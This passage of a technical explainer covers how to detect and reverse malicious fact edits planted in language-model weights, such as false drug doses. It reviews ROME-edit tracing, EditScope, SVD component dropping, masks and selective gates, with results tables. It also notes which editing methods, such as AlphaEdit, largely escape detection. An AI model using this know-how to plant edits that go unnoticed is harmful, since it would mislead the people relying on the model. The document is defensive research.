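Han and colleagues' examples show why more than one of these factors matters. Questions about the dose of acetaminophen are common. Reye's syndrome, a condition linked to giving aspirin to children with flu or chickenpox, is rare but can be fatal. An altered model might also recommend beta-blockers as the only first choice for high blood pressure. Doctors do prescribe these drugs for the condition, so the error would be easy to miss, and it could benefit a company that sells them. The hospital should therefore also ask who could profit from a wrong answer, and add questions that compare competing products.

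For the highest-priority facts, the list should include similar drugs, such as ibuprofen alongside acetaminophen. Several errors about related drugs would justify a closer look at the whole group. The test should also match real use, with the same system prompt and full-length answers.

A pharmacist should prepare the correct answers from a reference before anyone sees the model's. If the hospital later fine-tunes the model, it needs to test the model on every question again, because further training occasionally brings out a planted answer.

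## Finding and removing an edit from the weights alone

A tester who has neither the original weights nor a suspected fact can still examine the edited matrix. ROME usually makes the false answer far more probable than ordinary training would, which can help the tester identify and remove it. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* presents a method for each task. EditScope infers the inserted object, such as "Rome", from the edited matrix. A separate method is designed to restore the original answer without information about which fact changed.

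### Finding the edited matrix

The tester first needs to know which matrix to examine. ROME adds a multiple of the same row to every row of one matrix. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, more than 80% of these multiples have the same sign, so the edit moves most rows in the same direction and makes them more alike. For every kind of fact tested, an edit raised the average cosine similarity between pairs of rows to at least 60 times its normal value in GPT-2 XL and at least 8 times in GPT-J.

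The test fails on Llama 3 8B, where about half of the multiples are positive and half are negative, so the rows do not become more alike.

### How EditScope names the false answer

EditScope trains part of a model to translate an edited matrix into the answer that somebody inserted.

1. The researchers edit a model many times with ROME, changing one fact each time. They save each edited matrix together with its false answer. The training set has 600 such pairs, from 20 relations.
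2. They put one of the saved matrices into the model and feed it five new tokens with random vectors. These tokens mean nothing and stay the same throughout.
3. They adjust the other weights in the same layer until the model outputs the false answer that belongs to the matrix. The edited matrix itself stays fixed.
4. After training on all the pairs, they put in a matrix from a new edit and read off the model's output.

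Because the input never changes, the model's answer can depend only on the matrix. The table shows accuracy for relations that appeared in training and for 11 that did not. The researchers trained a separate version for each model and editing method.

| Edits | Relations seen in training | Unseen relations |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 99.40% | 99.70% |
| ROME, GPT-J | 97.60% | 94.42% |
| ROME, Llama 3 8B | 96.47% | 91.21% |
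| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 91.20% | 87.45% |
| MEND, GPT-J | 99.72% | 99.52% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 91.19% | 83.35% |
| MEMIT, Mistral 7B | 66.19% | 61.21% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 2.83% | 0.08% |

The test on unseen relations is slightly easier than it sounds, because an answer to an unseen relation may still have appeared in training. For example, the same city can be the false answer for a birthplace, a headquarters or a place of death.

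EditScope fails almost completely on edits made with AlphaEdit. The researchers think this is because AlphaEdit does not make the new answer as excessively probable as ROME does. If so, EditScope works by detecting that excess probability, and a more moderate edit can escape detection. EditScope also produces an answer for any matrix, edited or not, so its output means little unless the tester has other evidence of an edit.

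A tester who knows that the answer is "Rome" still doesn't know which landmark the attacker moved there. The researchers trained another classifier to guess the edited fact's relation from 30 options. It was right 65% of the time for GPT-2 XL but only 27% for Llama 3 8B, compared with about 4% for a random baseline. The tester would still have to find the subject. An unusual answer such as "8,000 mg" would narrow the search much more than "Rome", because few drugs have a dose limit that high.

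A larger problem with using EditScope in practice is that the researchers made its 600 training examples by editing the original matrix, which the tester described in the paper does not have. A tester who had the original could subtract it from the suspect matrix and identify the edited subject from the difference, as Sun and colleagues did. With only the suspect model, a tester would have to make the training edits on top of the attacker's, and the researchers did not test whether EditScope would still work.

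### Splitting a matrix into strong and weak parts

The repair method needs no training examples. It uses singular value decomposition, a standard way of writing any matrix as a sum of rank-one components:

$$W' = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots + \sigma_r u_r v_r^\top$$

The columns $u_i$ are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and so are the rows $v_i^\top$. The singular value $\sigma_i$ is the strength of component $i$, and the components are ordered from strongest to weakest. For a key $q$, component $i$ adds $\sigma_i u_i (v_i^\top q)$ to the layer's output.

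A ROME edit is also a column times a row. If it is much stronger than the matrix's ordinary components, it becomes almost identical to the first one. Holmov and colleagues found that after a ROME edit in GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's push towards its answer was 35 times the normal size. The repair therefore drops the $k$ strongest components and keeps the rest:

$$\tilde W = \sum_{i > k} \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

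For example, take the identity matrix as the original and an edit that adds 9 in the first direction:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The edited matrix has one component of strength 10 and one of strength 1. Dropping the stronger one leaves

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

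For the key $(1,0)$, the original layer returns $(1,0)$, the edited layer returns $(10,0)$, and the repaired layer returns $(0,0)$, so the repair removes the edit without restoring the original value.

A weak edit causes a different problem, because dropping the strongest component can then destroy ordinary knowledge and leave the edit in place. Suppose the original matrix has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and the edit adds 2 to the second entry, making it 3. The strongest component is still the 10, which holds ordinary knowledge.

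Real models lie between these two cases. The researchers compared the rows of each ROME update with the rows of the edited matrix's components. For GPT-2 XL, the cosine similarity with the strongest component was 0.98, so that component closely matched the edit. For GPT-J, it was 0.77. For Llama 3 8B, it was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several of the strongest components.

### How often the original answer returns

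The researchers used ROME to make 310 single edits in each model and then dropped between 1 and 15 components. They counted the original answer as restored if the repaired model predicted the same next token as the original model.

| Model | Restored after dropping one component | Best result (components dropped) | Planted answer still given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1% | 94.5% (11) | 1.3% |
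| GPT-J | 32.3% | 80.0% (14) | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5% | 80.0% (15) | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.9% | 62.9% (13) | 26.1% |

The results for R-ROME, the corrected version of ROME, were almost the same. A tester without the original model could not have picked the best number of components to drop, but for ROME, dropping 15 in every model would have given results within 1.3 percentage points of the best.

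The repair removes planted answers more often than it restores the originals. In about 18% of cases, the repaired GPT-J gave neither the planted nor the original answer. One edit to Llama 3 8B changed the singer Doug Paisley's citizenship from Canada to Belgium, and after the repair the model answered "the United States".

Comparing only the next token can also misjudge a repair. The original GPT-J continued "Malha, in" with "the state of São", and the repaired model continued it with "the north of the country". These count as a match because both begin with "the". But a repaired GPT-2 XL that output "footballer" instead of "soccer player" for David Beckham counts as a failure. Returning to the original model's answer counts as a success even when that answer was wrong, as with Llama 3 8B's original answer that the French aviator Charles Nungesser was native to the United States.

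Repairing ROME edits did little visible further damage to the model's general performance. On six tests of language and knowledge, Llama 3 8B scored about as well after the repair removed its 15 strongest components as it had with the edit in place. The researchers did not compare these scores with the unedited model's, so it is unclear whether the repaired model performs as well as the original.

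Dropping components can also help identify an edited matrix in a model such as Llama 3, where comparing rows fails. The researchers had models continue 100 Wikipedia passages with 0 to 15 components dropped. Llama 3 8B produced an average of 1.36 different continuations per passage with the original matrix and 1.84 with an edited one, because the edited matrix's strongest components had more influence on unrelated text. The gap is small, and a tester without the original matrix would have to judge what is normal from other layers or similar models.

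### Why the original answer is still there

In the identity-matrix example, the original value was lost for good, but most original answers in the experiments came back. One reason is that a real matrix has thousands of components, so losing 15 of them removes only a little of what it stores. Holmov and colleagues found another reason when they measured how much each layer of GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 3B contributed to the final answer before and after an edit. Later MLP layers behaved much as before, while attention in later layers copied far more from the edited position. The edit seems to overwhelm the original answer, so reducing the excess restores it.

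They tested this by setting some of the edited matrix's weights to zero. The repaired matrix is

$$\hat W \odot K$$

where $\hat W$ is the edited matrix and every entry of $K$, the mask, is 0 or 1. They trained one mask on 3,000 edits to different facts and then applied it to edits that it had not been trained on. If each edit relied on its own set of weights, a shared mask would not work. But a mask that removed 10% of the weights in GPT-2 XL's edited matrix made the original answer more probable than the planted one in 82% of new ROME edits. The figures were 79% for Llama 3.2 3B and 68% for Qwen2.5 7B. For MEMIT edits they were between 70% and 78%.

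The mask's effect on general ability varied. ROME had raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 17.8 to 44.5, and the mask brought it down to 25.7. In Llama 3.2 3B, MEMIT had raised perplexity from 9.46 to 10.78, and the mask raised it further, to 12.53.

Holmov and colleagues also applied the mask while making new ROME edits, and edit success fell from 98% to 38%. They suggest that developers could use this to lock a model against editing. That could work on a company's own servers, but an attacker who has downloaded the weights can remove the mask. Training a mask also requires the original model, so the method suits developers more than a hospital with a suspect copy.

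### Edits made with other methods

The number of components a tester must drop depends heavily on the editing method. The table shows the best results from *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* for single edits and for 1,000 facts inserted together, with the number of components dropped from each edited matrix in brackets.

| Method and model | Restored, single edits | Restored, 1,000 edits together |
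|---|---|---|
| MEND, GPT-2 XL | 74% (1) | Not tested |
| MEND, GPT-J | 71% (1) | Not tested |
| MEMIT, Mistral 7B | 75% (54) | 67% (490) |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 55% (33) | 47% (1,065) |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 81% (475) | 81% (550) |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 64% (2,162) | 63% (1,065) |

Inserting the 1,000 facts in ten rounds of 100 instead of all at once made little difference.

These results are less useful than those for ROME because a tester would not know how many components to drop. For MEND edits in GPT-J, dropping one component restored 71% of the original answers, but dropping two restored only 11%. AlphaEdit requires dropping far more components. The edited matrices in Llama 3 8B have 4,096 components each, so the best repair dropped more than half of them, including all the strongest. The tests of general ability covered only ROME edits and the loss of 15 components, so they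 do not show whether a model would keep its general ability after losing that many.

### Writing the true answer back in

Dropping the strongest components removes honest corrections along with planted falsehoods. A tester who has already found the false fact can use a second edit to put the true answer back, and ROME's formula shows what happens if this edit uses the same layer, key and matrix $C$ as the attacker's. Let $b^\top$ be the row of the edit, scaled so that $b^\top k = 1$. The attacker's edit gives

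$$W' = W + (v_{\text{false}} - Wk)\,b^\top$$

This layer returns $v_{\text{false}}$ for the Eiffel Tower's key $k$. The tester now edits it to return $v_{\text{true}}$:

$$W'' = W' + (v_{\text{true}} - v_{\text{false}})\,b^\top = W + (v_{\text{true}} - Wk)\,b^\top$$

The false value has cancelled out. In the worked example for ROME, the original layer returned $(1,1)$ for the tower and the attacker changed this to $(2,0)$. A second edit that restores $(1,1)$ adds

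$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

which is exactly the opposite of the first edit, so the matrix returns to its original state.

A real correction will be less exact, because the tester does not know the original vector and has to search for one that makes the model output "Paris". The result is the original model with a ROME edit towards the truth, including the usual side effects on similar facts. If the tester edits a different layer from the attacker, the attacker's edit towards "Rome" stays in the model and the correction has to outweigh it, so the false answer could return for some wordings of the prompt.

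A second edit also corrects only the false facts that someone has found. An attacker who planted one false dose may have planted others, so it is safer to replace the model with a clean release if one exists.

### Removing chosen edits and keeping the rest

Jiang and colleagues developed a more selective version of the component-dropping method. They start from the same decomposition but weaken individual entries of the rows and columns instead of discarding whole components. They hypothesize that different edits depend mostly on different entries.

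Suppose a strong component has the row $(0.6, 0.8)$ and supports two edits, one for the Eiffel Tower with the key $(1,0)$ and one for the Colosseum with the key $(0,1)$. Multiplying the first entry by 0 gives $(0, 0.8)$, and rescaling the row to its original length gives $(0,1)$. The component now adds nothing for the Eiffel Tower, but it still supports the Colosseum edit, slightly more strongly than before.

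In the real method, training sets a multiplier (called a gate) anywhere between 0 and 1 for each of the 256 or 512 strongest components. The original model is not available as a target, so Jiang and colleagues use the suspect model without any of these components as a stand-in. For each chosen fact, training brings the repaired model's predictions closer to the stand-in's. It also penalises changes at tokens other than the last one in the subject's name, to protect the remaining edits.

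Their main test put 100 edits into a model and tried to undo 50 of them. For comparison, they also corrected the same 50 facts with a second edit, using AlphaEdit on the layers the first edits had changed. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. "Restored" is the share of chosen facts for which the next token matched the original model's, and "kept" is the share of other edits for which the next token didn't change.

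| First edits | Restored, gates | Restored, second edit | Kept, gates | Kept, second edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, CounterFact | 76% | 76% | 84% | 91% |
| ROME, zsRE | 73% | 61% | 87% | 86% |
| MEMIT, CounterFact | 59% | 59% | 55% | 77% |
| MEMIT, zsRE | 47% | 38% | 49% | 47% |
| AlphaEdit, CounterFact | 50% | 51% | 57% | 79% |
| AlphaEdit, zsRE | 41% | 40% | 49% | 46% |

Both approaches preserve far more than dropping the components, which kept only 31% of the other ROME edits on CounterFact and 4% on zsRE. Neither is clearly better, since the second edit kept more of the other edits on CounterFact, and the gates restored more of the chosen facts on zsRE when the first edits came from ROME or MEMIT. These figures are averages of only two runs, so small differences mean little.

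The test with one fact is more relevant to a hospital that has found a single false dose. When Jiang and colleagues undid one ROME edit out of 100 in Llama 2 7B, the second edit restored the original answer for 89% of CounterFact facts and kept 98% of the other edits. The gates restored 86% and kept 93%. The second edit is also simpler. Its target in these tests was the imperfect stand-in, but a hospital that knows the correct dose could use that as the target instead, though Jiang and colleagues did not test this.

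The gates also work less well on prompts worded differently from those used to train them. Jiang and colleagues trained the gates on reworded prompts, then tested them on the exact prompts from the original edits. For ROME edits to CounterFact facts in Llama 3 8B, the share of restored answers fell from 76% to 46%. A tester should check a repaired fact with several wordings that were not used in the repair.

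Edits overlap more and are harder to separate when the model contains 1,000 of them. After MEMIT inserted 1,000 CounterFact facts into Llama 3 8B, the gates restored 30% of the 50 chosen answers and kept 28% of the others. The second edit restored none of the 50 chosen answers.

Jiang and colleagues leave the search for harmful edits to detectors such as DEED and KETI. They note that detection errors could carry over into the repair, but they did not measure the effect. A missed edit would stay in the model, and a false alarm could lead the tester to alter a fact nobody had edited.

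### Larger models and claims taught through text

The largest models in these repair experiments had 8 billion weights, and none used a mixture-of-experts design. In such a model, the tester would have more matrices to examine, and each might contain only a small part of the change. Results already get worse between GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5 7B, but they also differ between models of similar size, so scale is not the only cause.

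These experiments also tested removal only on edits made with known editing methods, not on claims taught through SDF or poisoned pre-training text. Dropping the strongest components would probably not remove such claims, because this training can spread small changes over many matrices instead of adding one strong component to a few. AlphaEdit's changes are also less concentrated than ROME's, and they were much harder to reverse.

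The closest evidence on SDF covers only finding a claim, not removing it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined models that were each trained on one of five false claims, including the ones about cakes, Roman concrete and the Kansas vote. Most of the models learned from 40,000 documents each. The differences between a model's internal vectors before and after training contained readable traces of the claim. Using fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text weakened the traces, but it also affected how far the model adopted the claim. Slocum and colleagues added web pages to their training text, which may therefore have weakened the traces in their models.

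This comparison requires the earlier model, and anyone who has a trustworthy earlier model can go back to it instead of repairing the altered one. A false claim learned in pre-training is harder to deal with, because there may be no finished version of the model without it. The developer would have to find the false text and retrain without it, or teach the model the correct fact and test whether the correction holds.
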